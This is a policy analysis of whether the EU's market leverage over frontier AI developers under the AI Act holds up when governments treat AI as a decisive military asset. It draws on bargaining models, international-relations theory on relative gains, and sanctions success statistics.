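# Market leverage versus strategic stakes when AI becomes a decisive military asset

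## The argument and the terms it rests on

Market leverage is the power to change a foreign company's or state's conduct by setting conditions on access to one's own customers. The European Union has a great deal of it. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, puts the EU's single market at roughly 440 million consumers and about 17 per cent of world GDP. However, the EU has few AI companies near the frontier. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come mostly from American developers, with Chinese developers some months behind. So to influence how companies build and release these models, the EU sets conditions for selling them in Europe and relies on developers wanting to sell there.

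On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on these developers. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this makes Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Critics doubt that this power will last if governments come to believe that AI decides who wins wars. They argue that such governments would rather see their companies lose the European market than let European rules slow them down, and that the companies would go along.

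### How rules spread from a large market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article to describe the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) follows Bradford in separating two forms of it. In the de facto effect, companies offer EU-compliant products in other countries although no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments write similar laws. The usual example of both is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

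Behind the de facto effect lie two decisions by a company. It has to decide that Europe is worth the cost of compliance, and then that one product for everybody is cheaper than a European version plus another for the rest of the world. Bradford listed five conditions under which both decisions tend to favour Brussels:

- The market is large enough that leaving it costs more than complying.
- The regulator has the capacity (staff, expertise, sanctions) to write workable rules and enforce them.
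- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise companies would meet them anyway.
- The targets cannot move away. A bank can shift capital to a friendlier country, but a rule on what Europeans may buy holds wherever the seller is based, because the buyers stay put.
- Products are hard to divide. Divisibility is how cheaply a company can offer one version under one market's rules and another version elsewhere.

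Siegmann and Anderljung add that if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and customers stop buying it, the market shrinks and companies have less reason to stay in it. They assess divisibility by the stage of development a rule affects. A rule that affects a basic feature forces "early forking", after which the company has to maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

Frontier models meet these conditions unevenly. Training a second model from scratch for Europe alone would be enormously expensive, but a filter, a label or a missing feature can differ by country at little cost. The EU seems weakest on regulatory capacity. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people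 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, a wider job than evaluation alone.

### What the AI Act asks of a frontier developer

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows the provisions as they now stand. The rules on general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, bind any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever that company has its seat. It must keep technical documentation of training and testing for the Commission's AI Office, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. (Some open-source models escape part of this.)

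The law places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

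These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale by then into line. Enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The July amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the law, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

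The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for ignoring that request is a fine with the same ceiling. So instead of obeying or leaving Europe, a developer could stay and pay the fine. A developer that earned a hypothetical fifth of its revenue in Europe would probably lose more by leaving than by paying the maximum fine, at least until the Commission fined it again.

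The Act's military exclusion covers only AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It applies to finished applications and does not mention the general-purpose models underneath them. A model on general sale in Europe therefore seems to stay under the Act even if the developer's home government also plans operations with it. A model that a developer builds for its own army and never offers in Europe seems to fall outside the Act's duties for models, because those duties attach to placing a model on the EU market and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point.

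So the Act does not restrict what the Pentagon may use. European rules would clash with American military interests only if Europeans buy the same model that American soldiers use, and complying with the rules does some military harm. That harm could come from a delay for safety work, or from documenting training methods and test results that Washington does not want a foreign regulator to have.

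### Decisive strategic advantage

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take control of the world. Bostrom asked whether a single project that built a machine far more intelligent than people could reach that position before anyone caught up. In policy debate the phrase is used slightly more loosely to mean a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, militarily or otherwise.

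Even the looser sense requires much more than military usefulness. Negele and colleagues expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, could bring automated intelligence analysis, better planning, large fleets of autonomous weapons, sophisticated cyber operations and perhaps new classes of weapon. A country could have most of that and still face a rival whose nuclear forces it cannot disarm. If leaders think AI is useful to armies only in the way good radar is, security is one interest they weigh against trade, and market leverage may well survive. The case against leverage is strongest where leaders think a lead in AI would be decisive. Because that case depends on what leaders believe, it could hold even if AI never delivers such an advantage.

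### The argument step by step

Its proponents rarely set the argument out in full. A reconstruction needs four premises and a conclusion:

1. The leaders of a state with frontier developers believe that advanced AI will give a decisive advantage to whoever leads in it.
2. Obeying the foreign market's constraint, meaning its limits on how companies develop, test, release or use a model, would cost that state part of its lead.
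3. The state values that part of the lead above the market.
4. The state can make its companies act on this valuation.
5. Therefore the threat to close the market fails to change how the companies build their models.

The argument gets most of its persuasive force from the first premise, but the second and third are harder to establish. Let *L* be the value the state puts on its lead, *c* the share of the lead it would lose through compliance, and *M* the value of the market. The third premise is then that *cL* > *M*. This can be false even if *L* is huge, because *c* may be close to zero. Documentation takes up a developer's staff time, for example, while a rule that delayed training for a year could eliminate most of a lead. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the particular constraint, which a general claim that AI is too important for Europe to regulate does not take into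 account.

European revenue also helps to pay for the lead. Negele and colleagues cite projections that a single training run will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if current growth continues, and infer that American developers will need foreign customers to recover the money. Let *r* be the share of the lead that would be lost if this revenue were lost. Refusing to comply then makes sense only if *cL* > *M* + *rL*. As *L* grows, *M* becomes negligible, as the critics say, but *rL* grows too, and in the limit the condition is *c* > *r*. If a country is six months ahead, and compliance would shorten its lead by one week while a smaller training budget would shorten it by three, a government that cared only about the lead would tell its companies to comply.

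One reply is that a government this worried could replace the lost revenue from its own budget, which would push *r* back towards zero. Whether a legislature would approve the money year after year depends on politics, not only on the size of *L*.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because people often speak of "the US" or "China" as if state and company were one decision-maker. A developer has shareholders, European staff and European contracts. Its government might order it to leave, compensate it for leaving or persuade it that leaving is right, and each option has drawbacks. If the government does none of these, the company compares its own compliance costs with its revenue, as Bradford's theory describes.

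### Where the argument comes from

An early statement is MathiasKB (2022), in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, a post of 13 January 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The post runs a version of Bradford's conditions through two scenarios. In a slow take-off, private companies improve AI step by step and all the conditions hold. In a fast one, governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes largely to the winner, and three conditions fail:

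- Market size fails because the winner would gain so much profit and power that giving up Europe would be worth it.
- Regulatory capacity fails because member states would block rules that conflict with their national interests, and because EU institutions lack diplomatic tools strong enough to alter such a race.
- The condition that targets cannot move away fails because developers would relocate, or lose to others that did.

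The post expects indivisibility to survive in both scenarios.

The post's argument is a sketch. In the comments, its author, MathiasKB, agreed that a fast take-off does not imply a government-led race, and explained that the post combines the two to get a pair of clearly distinct scenarios. The distinction matters because the argument depends on how governments view AI rather than on how fast it progresses. Progress might be very fast while companies still depend on customers, or slow while governments already treat AI as a weapon. Another commenter doubted that companies would resist constraints, since their managers and shareholders may themselves grow worried about control of AI. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* cites the post but tentatively concludes that the Brussels effect does extend to AI.

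The policy writer Anton Leicht reaches the critics' conclusion for different reasons. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that advocates of AI safety should stop trying to use countries outside the US and China to influence frontier development. The reasons are mostly political. AI has become a prominent issue, the US government watches who regulates its technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht calls sovereignty over domestic AI development a "strategic imperative" for Washington, but the essay's argument does not depend on AI deciding wars. The essay also reverses the fourth premise. When a European rule becomes too burdensome, Leicht expects the developer to enlist the US administration against it, in which case nobody has to force the company to give up sales.

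Leicht's scenario also ends differently from the forum post's. In the post, the developer leaves the European market, whereas in Leicht's account Europe backs down and the developer keeps both its customers and its methods. Both outcomes would count as failures of market leverage, but the first would show up as withdrawn products and the second as delayed or softened enforcement.

On divisibility, Leicht argues that EU law formally regulates market entry but in practice governs development, because developing wholly separate models for Europe is infeasible. If that is right, EU rules reach well beyond Europe, which gives foreign governments a reason to object. If developers could cheaply split their products, the rules would shape only the European version, so the EU would have little influence on the frontier and Washington would have little cause to resist.

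Negele and colleagues hold the middle position. They think Europe could trade market access for specific commitments, such as assurances about the capabilities of the models it receives. They cite precedents such as Switzerland, which obtained partial access to the single market only by accepting free movement of people. They also report that most leading AI companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission also says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it. But Negele and colleagues warn that Europe's access to the best systems may come to depend on how far AI is "securitised", meaning that governments treat it as a matter of security instead of ordinary commerce. Their example is a US rule, since revoked, that limited advanced chip supplies to 18 EU member states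 and controlled access to the trained parameters of closed models, even though many of the countries affected were NATO allies.

### Control and refusal

Negele and colleagues worry that the US will decline to supply Europe, while MathiasKB's forum post predicted that a developer willing to supply Europe would withdraw from it to avoid slowing down. Discussions of the subject often merge these two separate claims.

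The control claim is that states will give up foreign sales to keep control of a strategic technology. The refusal claim is that states and their companies will give up a foreign market rather than obey its constraints. In both, states put security above revenue, so evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

Export controls and refusals differ in what the state gains from the lost sales. An export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, gives up sales to keep a technology from somebody abroad. A refusal gives up sales to avoid a rule, and denying others the technology may be an unwanted side effect. A government that wants the world to run on its country's AI could restrict sales to an adversary and still regard the loss of the European market as a serious defeat. The alternatives differ too. If a government fears that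 a buyer will misuse a technology or pass it on, few half-measures will reassure it. A developer facing a European rule can comply in part, split the product, delay a release, pay a fine or lobby for an amendment. The refusal claim would come true only if the developer found all of these worse than leaving.

Control can still damage market leverage in another way. The EU cannot threaten a developer with the loss of sales that the developer's own government has already forbidden. In June 2026, a US order of this kind made the developer Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of its models, and no European rule prompted it. If such orders became routine for the best models, the EU would lose its leverage over those models even if no one had refused to obey it.

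Much of the familiar history, including government limits on nuclear and encryption exports, is mainly evidence about control. A clean test of refusal would need a case in which a foreign market imposed a real constraint, complying with it carried a strategic disadvantage, and the supplier left even though its own government allowed the sale.

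## Bargaining theory: when the threat of losing a market works

A developer that dislikes a European rule has to weigh the burden of obeying it against the risk of losing its European customers. The comparison *cL* > *M* + *rL* captured part of this choice, but it treated the loss of the market as certain and ignored the ordinary expense of compliance. A slightly fuller model includes that expense and the probability of losing the market. Its numbers are made up and only illustrate how the terms interact.

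### A simple model of the threat

Suppose a developer complies if

*qM* > *C* + *dS*

where:

- *M* is the profit it expects from the European market over the years the decision covers.
- *q* is the chance that the EU really does exclude a developer that refuses.
- *C* is the cost of compliance, such as staff, testing and paperwork.
- *d* is the fall in the chance of winning the AI race that the constraint causes.
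- *S* is the value of winning, meaning the value of a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose *M* is €60 billion, *C* is €2 billion, *S* is €5 trillion and *q* is 0.5. Refusing has an expected cost of €30 billion. Complying costs €2 billion plus whatever the developer loses in the race, so the threat works only if *dS* is below €28 billion, or *d* is below 0.56 percentage points. The developer would comply with a rule that lowered its chance of winning from 50 to 49.5 per cent, but not with one that lowered it to 49 per cent. If *S* is €50 trillion, the limit on *d* falls to 0.056 points.

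So the critics are right that market leverage weakens as the stakes rise. Every tenfold increase in the stakes cuts the limit to a tenth. But the limit never reaches zero, so Europe can still enforce rules that have almost no effect on the race.

The result is also sensitive to *q*. If the developer sees only a 10 per cent chance of exclusion, the first limit drops from 0.56 to 0.08 points. Below about 3 per cent, the expected loss is smaller than the cost of complying, and the developer ignores even a rule with no strategic effect. A fine is an even weaker threat. A company with a hypothetical worldwide turnover of €200 billion risks at most €6 billion under the AI Act's 3 per cent ceiling. Replacing 60 with 6 gives a limit of 0.02 points, unless the Commission fines the company repeatedly.

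Europe's choice of *q* is constrained because exclusion also deprives Europeans of the model. *AI regulation*, a game-theoretic paper on regulatory competition, models a sequence in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or escalates, which can end with companies leaving. A developer that expects toleration has little reason to comply at the start. In *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*, Papyshev and Chan model EU regulators as balancing the market share of local firms against access to leading technology. They find strict rules rational only if the rules hit foreign firms harder than domestic ones and the foreign technological lead is "significant but not overwhelming". If that is right, better AI weakens market leverage in two ways, by raising *S* for the developer's government and by lowering *q* for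 Europe.

Successful threats may be hard to observe. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before anyone imposes them. So even if Europe had never excluded anyone from its market, that would be poor evidence that it lacks leverage.

### Sales also pay for the race

The model so far leaves out that European revenue helps to pay for computing power. Let *e*, which takes the place of the earlier *r*, be the fall in the chance of winning if the developer loses the European market. The condition becomes

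*q*(*M* + *eS*) > *C* + *dS*

If *e* is one percentage point, losing Europe costs the developer a further 50 when *S* is 5,000 and a further 500 when *S* is 50,000. The limit on *d* rises from 0.56 to 1.06 points in the first case and from 0.056 to about 0.56 points in the second. In the second case, nearly all of the leverage comes from the revenue's contribution to the race rather than from the profit itself.

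As the stakes grow without bound, the condition approaches *qe* > *d*, so high stakes alone still do not eliminate market leverage. This is the earlier comparison of *r* with *c*, discounted for the chance that Europe is bluffing. With *q* at 0.5, the developer complies as long as the rule does less than half as much damage as exclusion.

An older theory lies behind *e*. The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) that trade makes countries richer and so frees resources for their armed forces. Trade therefore helps a country's security when the partner is an ally and harms it when the partner is an adversary. On this view, the US government has a security reason to keep American developers in Europe, separate from their profits. That reason is stronger if European customers would otherwise turn to Chinese models, because China would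 then gain the revenue that American developers lost.

Public money could reduce *e* as well as *r*. Investors might also make up the shortfall, although they lend against expected sales, which include sales in Europe. The size of *e* also depends on whether a lack of money is holding developers back.

### When computing power is scarce

Daan Juijn, director of research at the think tank Arq Foundation, thinks the shortage of chips will undo Europe's leverage. He co-wrote *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a fictional scenario that had a large audience in Brussels, in which Europe falls behind in AI and loses its independence over five years. Juijn told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, that the AI Act assumes that American providers want the European market. If computing power becomes very scarce,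 he said, there will be "very little incentive for US AI providers to keep serving the European audience".

A developer with spare chips loses all its profit from European customers when it leaves, but one whose chips are all busy can give the European share to customers waiting elsewhere. It then loses only the amount by which Europeans outbid the next-best use of the same chips, and this opportunity cost is the correct value of *M* in the model. If the developer can earn 50 of the 60 elsewhere, *M* is 10, and the first limit falls from 0.56 to 0.06 points.

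Scarcity also reduces *e*. If other customers replace five-sixths of the lost profit, they also replace most of the lost money for computing power, and a one-point loss in the chance of winning shrinks to about a sixth of a point. The loss could even become a gain. If the developer has plenty of money but cannot buy more chips at a reasonable price, losing its European customers would free chips for research, which might raise its chance of winning. With *e* negative and the stakes very high, no rule with a positive *d* passes the test *qe* > *d*. This is probably the strongest theoretical case against market leverage, and it requires a shortage of chips as well as high stakes.

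| Assumptions (*M* = 60, *q* = 0.5, *C* = 2 unless stated) | Highest *d* at which the threat works, *S* = 5,000 | Same, *S* = 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales do not affect the race | 0.56 points | 0.056 points |
| Losing Europe costs 1 point (*e* = 1) | 1.06 points | 0.56 points |
| 50 of the 60 can be earned elsewhere, and sales do not affect the race | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |
| 50 of the 60 can be earned elsewhere, and *e* is a sixth of a point | 0.14 points | 0.09 points |

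How much of the profit a developer could replace depends on conditions outside Europe. If it already charges the most its customers will pay, it can sell the European share elsewhere only by cutting its price, possibly for everybody. If it has been turning customers away at the current price, it can redirect the chips to them at almost no loss. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* supports the case for a shortage, arguing that the chip supply chain already runs at full capacity, so any chip in a European data centre is one fewer somewhere else. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will reach 373 gigawatts in 2031, with slightly under 5 per cent of it in Europe and about 70 per cent in the United States. These figures cover supply and location but not what customers on each continent would pay, which determines *M*.

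The scenario *Europe 2031* describes a different failure of leverage. In 2029, the US government rations access to frontier AI by country and halves the capacity that American cloud companies provide to most of Europe. This is an act of control, since no developer is refusing a European rule. The EU considers retaliating with its "trade bazooka", the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which would let it restrict access to its market. The vote falls short of a qualified majority, so *q* is zero and the threat of losing Europe's market is never tested.

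### The scenario's critics

Max von Thun replies in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that access to Europe's market is one of its strongest levers. Von Thun cites an analysis estimating that AI companies confined to the American market would have to earn an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers. That comes to about $2 trillion a year, which does look out of reach, but the EU can close only its own market. A developer expelled from it could still sell in Britain, Japan, India and Brazil, so the calculation is better evidence of the value of foreign customers in general than of Europe's share of them.

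A reader commenting on von Thun's essay argues that market power works if selling subscriptions remains the main business of AI companies. European consumers matter less if the companies can earn more by using their computing power for other purposes, such as serving American businesses. The commenter adds that Europe's position would be much better if skilled workers turned out to be scarcer than chips, since AI companies would then need European workers to turn their models' abilities into economic output.

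In a July 2026 essay, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, argues that the scenario requires a chain of assumptions to hold together, including that the best models keep a lasting lead and that an economy without them is ruined. To dispute the first assumption, Kaltheuner cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap between frontier models and those behind them has shrunk to three or four months on average, from as much as one to two years in 2023 and 2024. By contrast, *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a widening gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives.

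If Kaltheuner is right and models become interchangeable, the effect on leverage is mixed. Europe would lose little by excluding a developer, because it could use a substitute, so *q* should rise. *S* should fall, since a lead that disappears within months is worth less. But competition would also push prices down towards the cost of computing, and thinner margins in Europe would leave a developer with a smaller *M* to lose. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a debate hosted by Jahangir (2026), the scenario's co-author Maximilian Negele answered that computing capacity would still matter if models became commodities, because it determines how many of them a country can run and how intensively. That is a good reply about Europe's dependence, but it doesn't show whether a developer could replace its European customers.

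Von Thun and Kaltheuner mostly object to the scenario's remedy of getting many more data centres built in Europe, partly by American companies. The scenario treats these data centres as a new source of leverage. Juijn says in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) that Europe could in the worst case cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil. In the model, this would add a second loss to *M*, the use of the chips, and scarcity would increase that loss rather than reduce it. Kaltheuner doubts that this would restrain Washington, and points out that Europe's energy trade with Russia did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, although the war made little economic sense.

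### When the company would comply and its government would not

The model has so far treated the developer and its home state as one decision-maker with one *S*, but they are likely to value victory very differently. A company that wins the race gets profits and perhaps a place in history, while a state gets military dominance or avoids living under someone else's.

Suppose the company's *S* is 5,000, the state's is 50,000, and a European rule would lower the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. If sales do not affect the race, the company expects to lose 30 by refusing and 12 by complying, so it complies. The state, counting the company's profits as its own, expects to lose 30 if the company refuses and 102 if it complies, so it prefers refusal by 72. Because the company gains only 18 by complying, the state could in principle pay it 18 to refuse and still be much better off.

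Whether a state would overrule the company depends on how hard that is. Compensating the company requires a budget, and ordering it to leave a foreign market requires legal authority and provokes a fight with an ally. Threatening Europe with tariffs may be easier. If the threat lowers *q* far enough, the company will ignore the rule without being paid or ordered to. Von Thun argues for market leverage but still expects American cloud companies to put their own government's wishes before European regulation whenever the two conflict. If so, the company's calculation matters only as long as the US government doesn't intervene.

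The revenue effect can remove the disagreement. When *e* is one point, the state's expected cost is 280 if the company refuses and 102 if it complies, so the state also wants the company to obey the same rule. The state and the company would still disagree about rules that do between 0.56 and 1.06 points of damage. A government that considers only the damage from a European rule, and ignores what European revenue pays for, will overrule its companies too often even by its own standards.

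### One version for Europe, another for home

So far the developer has had two options, to comply everywhere or to refuse. Divisibility adds another. Let *F* be the extra cost of maintaining a separate European version. The version at home is then free of the constraint, *d* drops out, and the developer will offer the European version if

*q*(*M* + *eS*) > *C* + *F*

For the rule with a 0.2-point loss, with *S* at 50,000, *F* at 4 and no revenue effect, complying with one version everywhere would cost 102, refusing has an expected cost of 30, and splitting the product costs 6, so the developer splits it. At the lower stakes, the three costs are 12, 30 and 6. The developer still splits the product, but would comply worldwide if splitting were impossible. As stakes rise, developers therefore tend to move to a separate European version before any of them leave Europe.

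The threat of losing the European market has led companies to give European customers a product that follows European law, but it has not changed how they build the most capable models. A separate European version may be all the EU wants from a rule about labels or privacy. It is close to useless for a rule against models that could help start a pandemic, because the unconstrained version exists elsewhere and its effects would cross borders.

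If *F* is large, the developer again faces a hard choice. This might happen if a rule about training requires a second training run. With *F* at 40, splitting costs 42, which is more than the expected cost of refusing, so the developer in the high-stakes example refuses. The model predicts outright refusal in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the rule applies to development, a separate version is expensive and the strategic damage is more than slight. A late European release is often a cheap form of splitting, because the home version comes out on time and the developer loses only some months of European sales.

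### Relative gains and expected conflict

Since the 1980s, scholars of international relations have argued about whether states care only about their own gains or also about how those gains compare with others'. Joseph Grieco's 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* expresses the second view by writing a state's utility as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. If *k* is large enough, a state turns down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more. The claim that governments will sacrifice the European market to keep their lead in AI applies the same idea to technology.

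Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern about a rival's gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. In the model, states want only to do well for themselves, but they worry about a rival's gains when the rival could later use those gains against them by force. When war is too costly to be a real option, the worry fades and cooperation becomes possible. For AI, this implies that a government's *S* can change. It should rise with evidence that a lead can be turned into usable military power, and fall if nuclear weapons or quick imitation make the lead unusable.

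Grieco's formula has two parties, while the dispute over AI rules has at least three. Washington's *S* comes from competition with China, not from fear that Europe will win the race. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matters much less as the number of competitors grows. One reason is that a state that refuses a good deal with one partner falls behind the states that keep trading. If the American government gave up Europe to deny Europeans a say over AI, it would weaken itself relative to China, and *e* measures the size of that loss.

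The third party also affects *d*. If Chinese developers want European customers and obey the same rule, the rule slows both sides and may have almost no effect on who wins. If they care little about Europe, or obey only on paper, the rule slows only the American developers. The same rule can therefore have a different *d* depending on how evenly the EU enforces it.

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, adds the expectation of future conflict. A state that gives in to economic pressure loses something now and also looks easier to push next time. This second loss matters a lot if the state expects many more disputes with the country applying the pressure. Drezner therefore predicts that targets generally concede more to allies than to adversaries, and opens with two contrasting cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost it about half of its pre-war national product,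 but it did not withdraw until it was defeated in war. Israel, facing the loss of $10 billion in American loan guarantees, changed its government in 1992 and then agreed to freeze new settlements.

That should favour Europe, which is an American ally, but in Drezner's theory the advantage depends on how many disputes the target expects. An American government that sees the AI Act as one in a long series of European attacks on American technology companies may treat a concession to Brussels almost like a concession to a rival. American companies have a similar worry, since a developer that accepts Europe's terms may soon face demands from other large markets. In the model, both concerns act like an increase in *C*.

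### When winning is itself dangerous

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption made so far that winning the race is good for the winner. It models two states that each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe may be greater than 1.

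Four situations can result. If the harm from a catastrophe looks small compared with the benefit of victory, both states race. If it looks extremely large, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to catch up.

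Roussel and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. A mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of victory. A state pauses even while its rival races only if that ratio exceeds about 8.9. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then gives a less certain advantage.

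A constraint can therefore have a strategic benefit as well as a strategic cost. If a European rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by *g*, and catastrophe would do harm *H*, the benefit of complying includes *gH*. If *H* and *S* are both 50,000 and the rule cuts the risk by 0.1 points, the limit on *d* rises from 0.056 to about 0.16 points, even without any revenue effect. But a government that valued this benefit highly enough would impose the rule without European pressure. The European threat makes a difference only if the benefit falls somewhat short of the cost, or if each rival would accept a restraint if the other did and a common condition for market access helps them coordinate.

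Roussel and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's limits. It has two players and one decision, with no middle course such as racing more carefully, and it treats the damage from a catastrophe as known. The 15 per cent figure is an assumption loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, and such evidence is a weak guide to how leaders weigh the danger against the prize. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. None of this affects the logical point that a state can have a selfish reason to accept a constraint that slows it down.

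### What theory cannot settle

The answer depends on three quantities that nobody has measured. Estimating *d* requires knowing how long a rule delays a developer and how much that delay matters. Suppose a month's lead raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. A rule that delays a developer by one week then has a *d* of about half a point. With *S* at 50,000, that is nine times too high if European revenue does not affect the race, and just acceptable if losing Europe would lower the chance of winning by a full point. No forecast of the AI race is precise enough to tell such cases apart.

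The value of *e* is just as uncertain. It is positive if money limits a developer's research, but may be negative if chips do. The main limit could shift from chips to money within a few years, because a chip shortage gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and the developers with the most revenue can then buy the output.

At least one published study estimates something similar to *S*. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* examines goods with both civilian and military uses, such as semiconductors and drones, and infers from trade policy what the US government would pay to win a conflict. Its estimate is 2.5 times annual US GDP, or about $75 trillion with GDP at roughly $30 trillion, which is more than the higher value of *S* used above. This estimate is for conflict in general. A decisive lead in AI might be worth more than victory in one war, or much less if other countries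 could soon copy it.

Governments also have a motive to exaggerate. If Brussels believes that Washington's *S* is enormous, it will expect its threats to fail and may not make them. American officials therefore gain by describing AI as a matter of national survival, whatever they privately estimate. European officials have a similar motive to overstate *q*. Officials can claim high stakes without giving anything up, so sales that a government or company has actually forgone are better evidence of what it would sacrifice.

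## Statistics: economic pressure against security aims

For more than a century, governments have cut off trade and finance to make other governments change their policies, and scholars have counted how often this works. When an attempt fails, the target has usually accepted an economic loss rather than comply, as the refusal claim predicts. If attempts fail much more often when the demands affect the target's military power, that is some evidence for the claim.

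### Success rates by aim

The best-known count of sanctions cases is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), a book from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank. It covers 174, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so the statistics use 204 observations.

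Hufbauer and colleagues define a sanction as a government's deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations, or the threat of it. They include a case only if the country applying the pressure wanted to change the target's political behaviour. They leave out ordinary trade disputes and most export controls that only restrict access to weapons or dangerous materials. Their cases are therefore closer to evidence about refusal than about control, but none resembles a product rule such as the AI Act.

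*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each observation twice on a scale of 1 to 4, once for how far the sender got what it wanted and once for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success, so a substantial contribution to a partly achieved goal is enough. The fall of the Nazi regime gets a 4 for the result but only a 2 for the contribution of sanctions, so it counts as a failure. Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54 per cent of observations, but only 34 per cent count as successes, because in the rest the sanctions contributed too little.

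The table shows the results by aim, along with figures for 1970 to 2014 from an update in the online magazine Cato Unbound. The two periods overlap.

| Sender's aim | Successes, 1914–2000 | Rate | Successes, 1970–2014 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% | 16 of 35 | 46% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 of 80 | 31% | 22 of 73 | 30% |
| Stopping a limited military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
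| Weakening military potential | 9 of 29 | 31% | 7 of 23 | 30% |
| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| All | 70 of 204 | 34% | 53 of 161 | 33% |

"Modest" means that the demand threatens neither the target's government nor its military capabilities. A dispute over a European AI rule would probably belong in the first row if Washington saw the rule as an administrative burden, but would be closer to the fourth if Washington saw it as an attack on American military power. In the longer period, the success rate in the fourth row is 20 percentage points lower than in the first.

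### When economic pressure acts alone

The 31 per cent success rate for weakening military potential is misleadingly high for this purpose. The row includes both world wars, in which sanctions were meant to make the enemy poorer and nobody expected them to change its mind. In seven of the nine successes, the sender also used military force, military threats or covert action. Excluding every episode with such measures, successful or not, leaves 15 observations with two successes, a rate of 13 per cent.

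Both successes came in the mid-1970s, when South Korea and Taiwan gave up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants under mild pressure from the United States. But both also relied on the United States for their defence, so defying it would have put their security at risk. The EU has no comparable leverage over the United States.

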